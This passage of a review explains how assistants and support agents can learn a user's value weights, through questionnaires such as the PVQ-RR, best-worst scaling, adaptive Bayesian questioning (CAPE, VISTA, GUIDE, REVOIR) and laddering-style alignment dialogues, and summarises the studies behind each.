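Lake and colleagues also found that most values were more stable in people who considered them important. For power over resources, the stability correlation was 0.92 for people around the 80th percentile of importance and 0.25 for people around the 20th. The exceptions were mainly benevolence and security, which were the most important values in the sample.

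The link with behaviour varies even more. *Values and Behavior* (Bardi and Schwartz, 2003) found that stimulation and tradition relate strongly to the behaviours that express them, hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction moderately, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally. *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* (Lee, Bardi and colleagues) proposes that the usual weak to moderate correlations understate the link for people who consider a value important. *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?* (Lake, Sneddon and colleagues) found that the link remains stronger for these people over time. Around the 90th percentile of importance, tradition correlated at 0.63 with related behaviour a year later and at 0.66 after two years, compared with 0.22 and 0.20 around the 10th percentile.

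Much of this research relies on people's descriptions of their own behaviour, so anyone who wants to look consistent could strengthen the correlations between values and behaviour. In *Value tradeoffs propel and inhibit behavior*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2017) guarded against this by having 1,857 people in four countries rate a partner's behaviour as well as their own. The nineteen kinds of behaviour expected to express the nineteen values were distinct in both sets of ratings. In *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China*, however, only eleven of the nineteen values correlated more strongly with the behaviours expected to express them than with those expected to express any other value.

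A questionnaire can measure a value well even if its scores correlate weakly with behaviour. Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019) argue in *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* that a value leads to an act only if the person believes the act expresses that value. Someone who cares deeply about nature but thinks recycling is pointless has no reason to recycle. A researcher who counts recycling as the behaviour that expresses concern for nature will find a weak link, even though the value weight is right, because the researcher's impact model is wrong for that person. A support agent could make the same mistake.

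The correlations in these studies show whether, for example, people who rate tradition highly do more traditional things than other people do. It would be more useful for an assistant to know how often a profile identifies which of two options a particular user will prefer, but a correlation doesn't show that.

### Rating or ranking?

When people rate values, they can call everything important. This problem gets worse if a system asks about only one kind of value. In an experiment that Roccas and colleagues describe, one group of participants saw only statements about openness to change, such as "I want to be independent and self-reliant". Of the 55 people in this group, 48 gave the first statement one of the two highest scores. Another group saw only statements about conservation, such as the importance of family safety, and afterwards rated their national identity as more important than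 the first group did. The questions influenced people's later answers but revealed very little about how people differed. An exercise coach that asks only "How important is your health to you?" would probably have the same problem.

Ranking forces people to distinguish between values, and it avoids differences in how people use a rating scale. Roccas and colleagues suggest that it may even help people understand their own priorities. But ranking takes a lot of concentration, especially with a long list. It can also produce false distinctions, because people who consider two values equally important, or impossible to compare, still have to put one first. Some may answer at random just to finish. And a ranking doesn't show how much more important one value is than another.

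The PVQ-RR always produces at least one tie, because it scores nineteen values and each score is the average of three whole numbers from 1 to 6, which has only sixteen possible results. Centring doesn't break the tie, because it subtracts the same number from both scores. The tie is accurate if the user is indifferent between the two values. If the scale is too coarse to pick up a real preference, the system needs another question, which it should ask only when the tie affects a decision.

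The questionnaire that Lake and colleagues used asks respondents to choose the best and worst of five values. These two choices settle the order of seven of the ten possible pairs, leaving only the order of the middle three values unknown. The task is easier than ranking the whole list, and respondents can't call everything important. However, a value that someone never chooses can end up with much the same score as one they chose once as best and once as worst.

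A system with one user can reasonably start with ratings, then use forced choices for the values whose order matters. Ratings cover the whole list quickly and let the user give equal scores to values that matter equally. Forced choices are more tiring, so it makes sense to save them for conflicts that the ratings don't resolve.

### Which values should the list contain?

Schwartz's list is the best tested, but there are other general ones. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, for example, compares it with a questionnaire in which 18 items, including social support and religiosity, form six types of value.

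A general list of values is practical because a system can reuse it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh built a system that reuses a user's PVQ scores. For each question the user asks, a language model rates the relevance of all nineteen values as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies each rating by the user's centred score for that value and passes the two values with the highest results to the model that writes the answer. It also indicates which relevant values the user considers unimportant.

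Suppose a user asks whether to leave the family business for a job abroad. The following scores are invented:

| Value | Centred score | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction of action | +0.9 | 1 | +0.9 |
| Personal security | +0.4 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| Tradition | −0.6 | 1 | −0.6 |

The answer should then focus on independence and, to a lesser degree, security, and give little weight to the family's customs. If the same user asks about a holiday or a quarrel with a neighbour, the same profile applies with new relevance ratings, so the user never has to fill in a second questionnaire.

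Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested their approach on 152 real profiles and 1,501 invented dilemmas. The model's answers fitted a user's profile better when it received only the values relevant to the question than when it received all nineteen. This shows that a system can apply a general profile to many situations, but not that users would have preferred the advice, because the researchers measured success by how well the answers matched the questionnaire scores.

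Liscio and colleagues prefer context-specific lists of values, which can fill gaps in general lists, such as the absence of health from Schwartz's nineteen values. They also object that experts wrote the general lists without involving the people whose values they describe.

Liscio and several colleagues developed a method called Axies for building context-specific lists of values. It starts with a collection of texts in which people discuss an issue. Software shows each annotator one comment at a time, choosing comments that differ from those already seen, so the annotator sees a wide range of opinions without reading everything. The annotators write down the values they find behind the comments and add keywords to define them. They then combine their lists, and the software points out values that might be similar enough to merge.

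A small group of experts still decides what the values are, and the people whose comments supply the material have no say. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend involving a representative set of people and updating the list over time. The method also takes a lot of work, because each new context needs its own texts and annotators. A system that has learned how much someone values cost-effectiveness in energy policy knows almost nothing about how that person wants to spend an evening. An assistant that helps with everything from diet to career choices would need many lists and would have to start again with each one.

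A general list also lets a developer compare a user's scores with published results and spot unusual ones, which is impossible with a list that nobody else has used. Even small additions make this comparison less accurate. Suppose an exercise coach adds three health items to the PVQ-RR and Clara answers 6 to each. Her overall average rises from 4.5 to 4.575, and all her other centred scores fall by 0.075. Their order stays the same, but they are no longer strictly comparable with scores from the standard version. The coach can avoid this by centring on the original 57 items only.

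A specialised coach needs a list of values for its own context, while a general assistant is better off with a common core, to which it adds a few values when a task requires them. Poole and Jahanbakhsh note that their method would work with any list that defines its values clearly enough, including one that comes from users.

### Are the answers too hypothetical or idealised?

Portraits are less hypothetical than questions such as "Would you give up salary for more free time?" because they don't ask people to predict what they would do. The answers also have some connection with later behaviour. Roccas and colleagues report that values measured one to two months before elections in Italy and Israel predicted which party people voted for. But voting is a broad choice that involves many values, so the answers may not predict everyday decisions.

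Centring corrects for someone who rates everything too highly, but not for someone who exaggerates only the values that sound admirable. Across Schwartz and Cieciuch's 49 groups, the median group's average centred score was highest for benevolence as caring (+0.79) and lowest for power over people (−1.40). People may really care most about those close to them, or perhaps few want to admit that they value power over others. The marginal link between benevolence and behaviour would fit the second explanation, but it would also fit Lee and colleagues' suggestion that social pressure makes most people act kindly, however much they value kindness.

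These two values rank in the same places so often that a system could guess their positions without asking anyone. A questionnaire is useful for showing how a user differs from this typical profile. A proper test would therefore compare advice based on a person's own scores with advice based on the average profile, as well as with advice based on no profile.

An idealised answer can be useful. Someone who overstates how much health matters to them because they wish they lived more healthily has still told a support agent what they want help with.

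The lack of context is a more serious limitation for an assistant that advises on particular decisions. The PVQ-RR deliberately leaves out the situation, because Schwartz wants to measure what matters to people in general. Howes and Gifford (*Stable or Dynamic Value Importance?*, 2009) sent 276 residents a realistic scenario about an environmental conflict and found that the importance people gave a value varied with the situation. A general score is therefore best used as a first estimate, which the system revises when the user faces an actual choice. Liscio and colleagues suggest asking what motivated a particular action.

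The timing of a questionnaire can also affect the answers. Rahman and colleagues had 200 adults in the United States write advice about other people's dilemmas and fill in part of the PVQ-RR after each one. Some first discussed one of the dilemmas with a chatbot that had been instructed not to recommend anything. Compared with those of participants who had only read a fixed text, their priorities moved 0.31 to 0.43 points towards values that serve personal interests, such as achievement and power. The difference had almost disappeared by the next dilemma. A chatbot that presents its questionnaire straight after helping with a difficult decision may therefore record a passing effect of the conversation as part of the user's lasting profile.

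## How can a system learn value weights from a few well-chosen comparisons?

When a questionnaire leaves two values tied, a system can ask the user to choose between them. It could in principle build the whole profile this way, but nineteen values make 171 pairs. Choosing the pairs well reduces the number of comparisons, but no method can guarantee the full order in fewer than 57, which is also the number of questions in the PVQ-RR, because each answer at best halves the number of orders that are still possible. A system can manage with five or ten comparisons only if it already knows something about how people's values are related, or if it needs only the part of the profile that affects a particular decision.

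### Pairs and small sets

A system can ask a user to compare two values or two options. The question "Which matters more to you, health or enjoyment?" requires no impact model, but it doesn't specify how much of each is at stake, so one user may think of a serious illness and another of a slight cold. Swing weighting, a technique from decision analysis, avoids this by fixing the amounts in the question. A choice between an early run and a late party is more concrete. If the system knows how each option affects health and enjoyment, the choice also shows something about how the user trades one for the other.

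Best-worst scaling gets more information from each question by asking for the most and least important items in a small set. *Testing and Extending Schwartz Refined Value Theory Using a Best–Worst Scaling Approach* (Lee, Sneddon and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-worst questionnaire that Lake and colleagues later used. It has 21 sets of five values. Each value appears five times, and any two values appear together exactly once. The two choices in each set settle the order of seven pairs, so all 42 choices settle 147 of the 210 pairs.

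The simplest way to score the answers is to subtract the number of times a person chose a value as least important from the number of times they chose it as most important. *The effect of similarity between owner's values and their perceptions*, a study of pet owners, puts this difference on a scale from −1 to +1. If someone chooses security as most important in four of the five sets that include it, and never as least important, security scores 0.8. Lake and colleagues used the square root of the ratio between the two counts, which separates the values more finely.

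Lee and colleagues tested the questionnaire in three studies with 1,606 people. The answers supported Schwartz's circle, agreed with the PVQ-RR and were reliable when people took the questionnaire again. *The best-worst scaling approach* (2008) reports that an earlier version took significantly less time than the Schwartz Value Survey. In Lake and colleagues' sample, 92% of people chose at least one value as most important in four or five of the five sets that included it. So nearly everyone had a clear favourite, but this doesn't show how consistent they were about the values in the middle.

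Everyone answers the same 21 sets, which is wasteful. Once someone has chosen security in four sets, their choice in the fifth is easy to guess. An adaptive method would ask about something else, but it would first have to calculate how likely each answer is.

### From scores to choices

People don't always choose the option that scores higher for them, especially when two options are close. Many adaptive methods represent this with the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The probability of a choice depends only on the difference between the two scores:

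P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring option's probability to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88% and a lead of 3 to 95%. The score is the value's importance when the user is comparing two values, and the weighted sum of the option's impacts when the user is comparing two options.

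The model also needs an assumption about how consistent people are. Developers usually set this with a number called the temperature, and the model divides the scores by it. At a temperature of 0.5, a lead of 1 point counts as 2, so the model predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring option more often.

### What is one answer worth?

Suppose a system is estimating how a user named Emma weighs health against enjoyment. It considers only two hypotheses, which it initially treats as equally likely. Under the health-first hypothesis, her weights are 0.8 for health and 0.2 for enjoyment. Under the enjoyment-first hypothesis, they are reversed. The system asks whether she would rather go for an early run (option A) or to a late party (option B). It has been given the impacts of both options, which are +2 on health and −1 on enjoyment for the run, and −1 on health and +2 on enjoyment for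 the party.

| Hypothesis | Score of the run | Score of the party | Difference | Probability that Emma chooses the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health-first | 1.4 | −0.4 | +1.8 | 0.858 |
| Enjoyment-first | −0.4 | 1.4 | −1.8 | 0.142 |

Emma chooses the run. By Bayes' rule, the system multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of her answer under that hypothesis. This gives 0.5 × 0.858 = 0.429 for health-first and 0.5 × 0.142 = 0.071 for enjoyment-first. Dividing both by their sum, 0.5, gives new probabilities of 0.858 and 0.142.

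Information theory measures the progress in bits. A system that considers two hypotheses equally likely has an uncertainty of 1 bit. With probabilities of 0.858 and 0.142, the uncertainty is 0.59 bits, so Emma's answer reduced it by about 0.41 bits. The reduction would have been the same if she had chosen the party.

Suppose the system had instead asked her to choose between a game of tennis, with an impact of +2 on both values, and a short walk, with +1 on both. The tennis scores 1 point higher under either hypothesis, so she would choose it with probability 0.731 whichever one is true. Her answer would leave the two hypotheses equally likely, and the question would provide 0 bits of information.

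A second question with the same impacts as the run and the party, but about different activities, gives the system 0.21 bits of information on average, about half as much as the first. The probability of health-first rises to 97% if Emma again chooses the healthier activity and returns to 50% if she doesn't.

These figures depend on the temperature. With a temperature of 0.5 instead of 1, Emma's first answer alone would have raised the probability of health-first to 97%. A system that overestimates how consistent she is can therefore become almost certain of her values from one answer given in a passing mood.

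### Choosing the next question

Before asking a question, a system can average the information it would gain from each possible answer, weighted by how likely that answer is. This average is the question's expected information gain. The system calculates it for every candidate question and asks the one with the highest average.

An easier rule is to ask about whatever the system is least sure of. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* that this ignores correlations. For example, an answer about tradition is also evidence about nearby values on Schwartz's circle. It may therefore reveal more about the whole profile than an answer about a more isolated value, even if the system was less sure about the isolated one.

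Bose and colleagues' system, CAPE, predicts a user's preferences about how an AI should answer, such as how much detail to give. It first learns from other people's complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. It then asks a new user about five of fifteen possible preferences and predicts the rest. In tests with simulated users, the answers matched the user's preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a language model with 8 billion parameters that had learned by trial and error to ask questions. CAPE's model of its users has only about 12,000 parameters.

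Most of CAPE's advantage came from the correlations. Choosing questions adaptively saved about one question per conversation. If the same is true of values, a developer should start with good data on how values correlate, such as the PVQ-RR answers that Schwartz and Cieciuch gathered, and refine the choice of questions later.

A question can also reveal a lot about the weights without settling any choice between options. Suppose a system estimates that one option beats another by 5 points, give or take 3, and that a third beats a fourth by 0.5 points, give or take 1. The first estimate is less precise, but it still shows which option the person prefers. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, therefore ask about pairs like the second, where the preference is still unclear. On datasets of human preferences between AI responses, their methods needed fewer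 answers than existing ones. This rule suits a system that has to get every pair right. An adviser has less need to resolve near-ties, because recommending the slightly worse of two almost equal options does the user little harm.

### Questions that could change the advice

A system can measure a question's worth by how much the answer would improve its advice. Suppose the system must recommend either the run or the party to Emma. While both hypotheses are equally likely, each option has an expected score of 0.5. After one answer, the system can recommend the option that fits the more likely hypothesis, which has an expected score of 1.14. The question is therefore worth 0.64 points.

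The second question would still provide 0.21 bits, but it is worth 0 points because neither answer gives the system a reason to change its advice. If Emma chooses the healthier activity again, the system still recommends the run. If she doesn't, the run and the party are tied. If Emma is instead deciding between the tennis and the walk, even the first question is worth 0 points, because the tennis is better under both hypotheses.

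Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply this principle to assistants based on language models. Their method, REVOIR, works as follows:

1. A language model lists several things the user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation so far.
2. The system simulates the user's answer to a possible question and updates the scores.
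3. It estimates how good its best action would be after each answer, and subtracts the cost to the user of reading and answering the question.
4. It asks only if the result is better than that of acting immediately.

In a simulated household, where the assistant planned tasks such as preparing food, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences. An assistant trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did better than an assistant that always asked. In a separate question-answering task, asking often had no advantage if the simulated user could easily correct a wrong answer. By the same logic, an assistant can try a playlist without asking, but should ask before it books a flight that the user can't cancel.

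REVOIR looks only one question ahead, which can make it stop too early. In Emma's case, the next question alone is worth nothing, but two more questions are together worth about 0.16 points, because it would take two answers in favour of enjoyment to reverse the recommendation.

A system can sometimes tell that a question is unnecessary without using probabilities. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* that a system should act whenever one action is acceptable under every preference the user might still have. Leaving the umbrella at home on a dry day is such an action. If every possible preference has a suitable action but no single action suits them all, the system should ask the question that distinguishes between those preferences. If no option meets the user's requirements, for instance because no apartment is within both budget and commuting distance, more questions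 about preferences won't help, so the system should suggest relaxing a requirement.

Current models ask too often by this standard. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 93% of 4,320 tasks, but 303 of its 321 errors were on tasks where it could already have acted. The same was true of 468 of Claude 5 Sonnet's 551 errors. The wording of the instructions explains part of this. Li and colleagues also tested matched pairs of tasks, where the model could act on one but not the other. When they spelled out what a complete response had to contain, the share of pairs in which GPT-6 Astra got both tasks right rose from 77% to 98%.

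How much a question burdens a user depends on their circumstances. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers a person who supervises several tasks at once, so that a question about one task uses attention that another may need. The agent can look for the missing information itself, or work on something else while it waits. Because some users also skip questions that take too much effort, *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026), which deals with surveys of groups, includes the probability of a response in the expected information gain. A demanding question that would provide 0.4 bits but gets an answer only half the time then has the same expected gain as an easy one that always provides 0.2 bits.

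Developers can also train an assistant to weigh these tradeoffs. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) does this using requests with missing information that is available to the training process but hidden from the assistant. The aim is to make good use of whatever effort the user is willing to give.

### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of questions. It is easy to explain to users, but people with typical profiles get too many questions and people with unusual profiles get too few.

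Standard adaptive tests, such as some professional exams, estimate one trait and stop when the estimate is precise enough, commonly at a standard error of 0.30. But a value profile has many dimensions, and a precise estimate of one is little help in estimating the others. If the questions are uninformative, the estimate may also never become precise enough for the test to stop.

Another approach is to stop when even the best remaining question would achieve little. An assistant that will use the profile for many purposes can measure a question's usefulness in bits of information. An assistant with one decision to make can stop when the expected improvement in its advice is smaller than the burden of asking. Xu and colleagues compared an information-based rule with the standard one, using real people's answers.

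### VISTA: 8 questions instead of 131

Xu and colleagues' system, VISTA, represents each person by 32 numbers and an estimate of each number's uncertainty. One neural network derives this profile from the person's answers. Another uses the profile to score statements such as "religion is important in my life" and its opposite, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the scores into the probability that the person would choose one statement over the other. Xu and colleagues trained both networks to predict answers they had held back. Nobody decided beforehand what the 32 numbers should mean, so the profile is called latent, or hidden.

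The profile then steers a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A third network turns the 32 numbers into a small adjustment to the model's internal activity, so that the model chooses answers as that person would. The language model itself doesn't change, and its prompt doesn't have to include the person's answers.

For their main data, Xu and colleagues used World Values Survey answers from 5,652 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each person had answered about 130 of 226 items on topics such as religion, politics, immigration, ethics and science. The researchers converted almost all the items into a choice between two statements. This loses some detail, because someone who finds religion very important and someone who finds it fairly important count as choosing the same statement.

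To choose questions, VISTA draws 64 plausible profiles from its current estimate of the person. It uses them to calculate each unasked question's expected predictive information gain, which is how much the answer would be expected to reduce uncertainty about the answers VISTA has to predict. Unlike ordinary information gain, this measure doesn't count information about parts of the profile that don't affect those predictions. VISTA asks the question with the highest expected gain, updates its estimate and repeats. It stops when the highest remaining expected gain falls below a set fraction of the highest gain at the start. Xu and colleagues set this fraction using other respondents.

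The researchers tested VISTA on 848 new people, asking each up to ten questions from a pool of 131. They measured results against the full-history gain, the improvement in predictions when the system knows all of a person's earlier answers. One question produced 43.5% of this gain, and two produced 70.1%. VISTA stopped after an average of 8.1 questions, or 6% of the pool, with 94% of the gain. Continuing to ten made no significant difference. The standard adaptive test stopped after 6.7 questions with 31% of the gain, and reached only 42% with the best threshold the researchers tried.

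The 94% figure is the share of the gain that was kept, not the share of predictions that were correct. In a separate test of the value model on this survey, knowing a person's full history raised prediction accuracy from 72.7% to 78.9%. The improvement is modest because many answers are easy to guess from what most people think. On items that divided respondents more evenly, accuracy rose from 59% to 71%.

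The savings also depend on the questionnaire. PrimeX, a survey of 858 Americans, covers opinions on medicine, science and risk as well as general beliefs about the world. On PrimeX, VISTA stopped after a quarter of the 33 available questions with only 62.5% of the gain. The standard test asked nearly all ten questions it was allowed and did about as well. The results probably differ between the surveys because the World Values Survey contains many questions on related subjects, so an answer about religion also helps predict answers about ethics.

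### What does the latent profile show about named values?

VISTA's 32 numbers are not weights for named values such as security or tradition. Xu and colleagues interpreted them afterwards by finding the main direction in which the profiles shifted the language model's answers. On the World Values Survey, this direction was religious traditionalism, which combined religious values and traditional morality with opposition to immigration. VISTA's estimates of where new respondents fell along this direction correlated at 0.73 with their actual positions.

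The British respondents had also filled in a questionnaire about moral foundations, which VISTA never used. Xu and colleagues found the pattern of survey answers that best matched concern for loyalty, authority and purity. VISTA's predictions also placed new people along this pattern with a correlation of 0.73. Xu and colleagues did not try to estimate Schwartz values from such a profile, but a developer could probably do so in a similar way, using a sample of people who had answered both the survey and the PVQ-RR.

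Without that step, VISTA's profile can predict which statements a user will agree with, but a support agent can't multiply it by the impacts of cycling or taking an umbrella. The profile is also hard for the user to correct, because 32 unlabelled numbers don't show that tradition is weighted too high, as a list of named weights would. Even with labels, the profile would cover only what the survey asks about, so it might include very little about stimulation or enjoyment.

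### GUIDE: named weights and simulated investors

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and names every weight. Its system helps people choose an investment portfolio. The dimensions, such as risk tolerance, are narrower than personal values, but the calculation is the same weighted sum. The system is given each portfolio's score on every dimension and has to learn how much each dimension matters to the user.

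GUIDE has 200 hypotheses, compared with two in the example with Emma, and each is a complete set of weights with its own probability. The system can ask the user to choose between two portfolios, to say which of two dimensions matters more, or to confirm a firm rule, such as a limit on risk. Statements in the user's own words also change the probabilities. GUIDE compares the kinds of question by how much each is likely to reduce its uncertainty about how the portfolios rank, and it stops asking when that uncertainty stays low for several rounds.

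GUIDE spends at least two turns finding out which dimensions are relevant before it estimates any weights in detail, and it can add more later. This partly solves the problem that a value missing from the list can never receive a weight. A new dimension must still correspond to measured features of the portfolios, so GUIDE can't account for a concern that the data don't cover.

Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE with five invented investors, ranging from an aggressive young saver to a cautious retiree, in 50 simulated conversations each. A language model played the investors. The researchers measured regret, or how far the recommended portfolio falls short of that investor's best option among the 75 available. After one turn, average regret was 0.28 for GUIDE and about 0.65 and 0.68 for two earlier systems. After five turns, GUIDE's regret was 0.04, more than 90% lower than either earlier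 system's.

Tiwari and colleagues credit the head start to the combination of expectations based on a survey of real investors and the search for relevant dimensions. A version that had both features but used only pairwise comparisons began at the same level of regret. Versions that lacked one or both features began with regret above 0.44. The other kinds of question helped in the first five turns. After that, they sometimes disturbed estimates that were already good, and for two of the five investors the pairwise-only version ended with lower regret.

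The test was favourable to GUIDE because each simulated investor judged options by a weighted sum with fixed weights, as GUIDE assumes. It shows that GUIDE can recover such weights when they exist, but real investors may not have them. Tiwari and colleagues recommend studies with human subjects.

### What if people don't fit the model?

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) compares adaptive questions with random ones for moral choices, such as which of two patients should get a kidney. It uses simulated people who break the usual assumptions.

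Some of the simulated people used a rule other than a weighted sum, such as a decision tree. For example, someone might reject any option that harms their family and only then consider the rest. When the system's model was very different from the person's way of deciding, adaptive questions were about as good as random ones. The system picks questions that its model predicts will be informative, and if the model is wrong, they may not be.

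Other simulated people changed their preferences after the first few questions. One of the two adaptive methods recovered well when the options had few features. When the options had many features and preferences changed drastically, both adaptive methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because they had chosen their questions based on outdated answers.

If people answered inconsistently mainly when two options were close, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, one adaptive method still did better than asking random questions. But if their weights varied from one answer to the next, adaptive questions helped only when the variation was small.

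Keswani and colleagues expect these problems to be worse for moral choices than for ordinary preferences. But someone who has never had to choose between a career and a family may be just as unsettled about personal values. A system can guard against these problems by including a few random comparisons and checking how well it predicts the answers. If the predictions are poor, it should reconsider its model before asking more questions of the same kind.

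The adaptive systems described here have had little testing with real users. CAPE, REVOIR and GUIDE were tested with simulated users. VISTA was tested with data from real people, but they had already completed an ordinary survey and never answered the questions VISTA chose.

In *Choice Vectors*, Watson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested quick comparisons with only twenty people and did not adapt the questions. Participants chose one statement from each of about ten pairs on style or moral stance, such as accepting sarcastic humour or preferring sincere, empathetic language. They usually finished within three minutes. The researchers had previously tried a long survey, which few people completed, and a chat, which about 20% abandoned after a few exchanges.

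Participants then compared texts that a language model wrote with and without an adjustment for their preferences. Between 70% and 85% of them found the adjusted text closer to what they had said they wanted. But at least some of the adjustments came from examples of writing that participants liked or disliked, so the result doesn't show how much the ten choices contributed.

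## What can a system learn by talking with the user about their values?

In a conversation, users can explain why they prefer one option to another and tell the system if it has overlooked the value that matters most to them. A choice between two options shows only which one they prefer. However, learning from conversation depends on users being willing to put in the time and on the system understanding their answers.

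### Laddering

Laddering is an interview method in which the interviewer starts with a detail of a situation or product and repeatedly asks why it matters. The answers form a chain from that attribute, through its consequences, to a value. According to *Why don't you do what you said you would?* (Chen, van Riemsdijk and colleagues, 2025), laddering comes from personality psychology, and software designers use it to find out what people need from a product.

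Suppose a user named Nora planned to go to a fitness class but stayed home. Her support agent asks what influenced her decision, and she says the class starts at six. The agent asks why that matters, and she says she would get home after her children had eaten. It asks why she wants to be there for dinner, and she says dinner is the only time of day when they all talk. When the agent asks why that is important, she says few things matter more to her than being close to her children. Her first answer is an attribute, the next two are consequences, and the last is a value.

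The chain also contains information about impacts. A class at six demotes closeness to her family, but a class at eight might not, so the agent can suggest a later class. The agent learns less about her value weights. Closeness to her children outweighed one fitness class, but she might decide differently if her doctor told her she urgently needed to exercise. The agent would still need comparisons to find out how she trades one value for the other.

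A ladder of "why" questions doesn't always lead to a value. Chen and colleagues found that some reasons were purely practical, such as the fear of going to jail for negligence, and that some preferences were a matter of taste. If the interviewer keeps asking why, the user will probably name a value anyway, because they have to say something and may want to finish the conversation.

### Why ask about a real choice?

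People asked "What are your values?" can answer with a word such as "family" or "honesty", which almost everyone would endorse. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes asking about a choice the person has made and what they paid attention to when they made it. Not everything they mention will be a value. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it is intimate enough for a good conversation. Only the second criterion reflects something they care about beyond the choice itself.

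The details also show what a person means by a value. Klingefjord and colleagues describe three versions of honesty. One person looks for weaknesses in the evidence behind their claims, another considers how the listener might misunderstand them, and a third notices whether their own words feel true to who they are. If all three asked an assistant to make an email more honest, the first might want it to add qualifications, the second to clear up an ambiguous sentence, and the third to leave a blunt remark alone. A questionnaire that gave all three the same score for honesty would not show these differences.

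Klingefjord and colleagues argue that such answers are also harder to fake, because only people who regularly act on a value know what they notice when they do. If someone starts with a political slogan, the interviewer asks about a choice in that person's own life, which usually leads to a more personal answer. The argument seems plausible, although an articulate person could still describe a value they admire but rarely act on.

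Past choices are less useful as evidence of a user's values when the user wants to change. Someone who wishes they were more adventurous may have no adventurous choice to describe. An interviewer could instead ask about a choice they regret, or about someone else's choice that they admire.

### The case for alignment dialogues

Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023 that support agents should hold "alignment dialogues", conversations in which the user and the agent try to make sure that the agent's support matches what the user needs. Their main argument is that behavioural data doesn't show what users still hope to do. They also argue that these dialogues let users find out how the agent models them. An agent that stores goals and values can discuss them in those terms, so a user who learns that it has ranked comfort above health can object.

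Third, an app that learns from behaviour could use what it learns to steer people towards whatever benefits its provider, without their noticing. Chen and colleagues expect an open conversation to reduce this risk because it engages the user's own judgement. This argument is weaker than their other two because conversations can also shift people's values.

An alignment dialogue starts with the immediate problem, such as whether to move today's run to tomorrow. The agent asks about deeper reasons only if it needs to update its user model. Chen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change that could make the model wrong:

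- The context has changed, for example because it is raining. The agent should adjust the impact of running in the rain.
- The user's internal state has changed, for example because they slept badly. The agent may only need to make an exception for today.
- The user wants something different, for example because they have lost interest in running. The agent should update the goal and perhaps ask about the values behind it.

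A missed run could have any of these causes, so the agent has to ask.

In focus groups, participants often asked why the system couldn't just learn from their behaviour. Chen and colleagues suspect that users face a trade-off between privacy, correctness and effort. An agent that neither tracks people nor asks them questions has little chance of giving them the right support. Participants differed in how much tracking and how many questions they would accept, so an agent could let each user choose.

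### How do people react when an agent asks why?

*Acquiring Semantic Knowledge for User Model Updates via Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2023) describes two online focus groups that gave the researchers reason for caution. The 13 adults who took part, with an average age of 26, read six scenarios in which a support agent talked to a fictional man named John, who had deviated from his plans for reasons such as bad weather, his mood or a birthday party. Most scenarios came with two versions of the conversation, one in which the agent dealt only with the immediate problem and one in which it tried to find the value behind John's decision.

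Most participants found the deeper questions annoying or beside the point, even when they understood the questions' purpose. The agent sounded sarcastic or passive-aggressive to them when it acknowledged John's values. One participant said a dialogue caused guilt, as if the agent were asking "oh is health more important than your comfort?" Participants preferred an agent that suggested an alternative, such as exercising on another day, and explained its advice.

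The study doesn't show which part of these conversations caused the problem. Chen and colleagues suggest that values may be too abstract, that the conversation may become personal too quickly, or that a request for reasons may sound like a demand for justification. The participants were also reading scripts and imagining how John would feel. People talking about their own lives might find the same questions more natural, or more intrusive.

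In the 2025 study, 234 people talked to a chatbot themselves. Each participant named a health goal and three situations in which it might be hard to keep. The chatbot picked one of these at random and asked about it, so participants were not necessarily explaining something they had actually done. It followed one of three scripts:

- The exploratory script, inspired by laddering, asked what influenced the participant's choice, why that was important, what feeling it gave them and why.
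- The focused script asked open questions about the social side of the situation, its context and the participant's values, and explained each term.
- The structured script asked the same three questions but offered lists of answers.

At the end, the chatbot inserted the answers into a summary, and participants rated how accurately and completely it gave their reasons.

| | Exploratory | Focused | Structured |
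|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the summary (1–5) | 4.03 | 4.06 | 3.96 |
| Completeness of the summary (1–5) | 4.12 | 4.17 | 3.78 |
| Experience of the conversation (1–7) | 4.13 | 4.37 | 4.41 |

Participants found the summary significantly less complete when they had to choose from lists. They enjoyed the exploratory conversation less than the focused one and felt less pride after it. Shame and guilt did not differ significantly between the scripts, but Chen and colleagues measured these emotions only after the conversation, so they could not tell how much the conversation had changed them. The accuracy ratings show little about whether an agent can interpret what people say, because the summary only repeated participants' own answers.

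Chen and colleagues also counted how often the open questions produced new information about values. About half of the answers to the direct question about values contained something new, and 30% of those contained new information about values, or roughly 15% of all answers. "Why is it important to you?" did about as well, at 14%. The final "why" of the exploratory script reached only 8%, mostly because 73% of the answers to it contained nothing new. An agent that asks either of the first two questions about a particular situation should therefore expect to learn of a new value from only about one person in seven.

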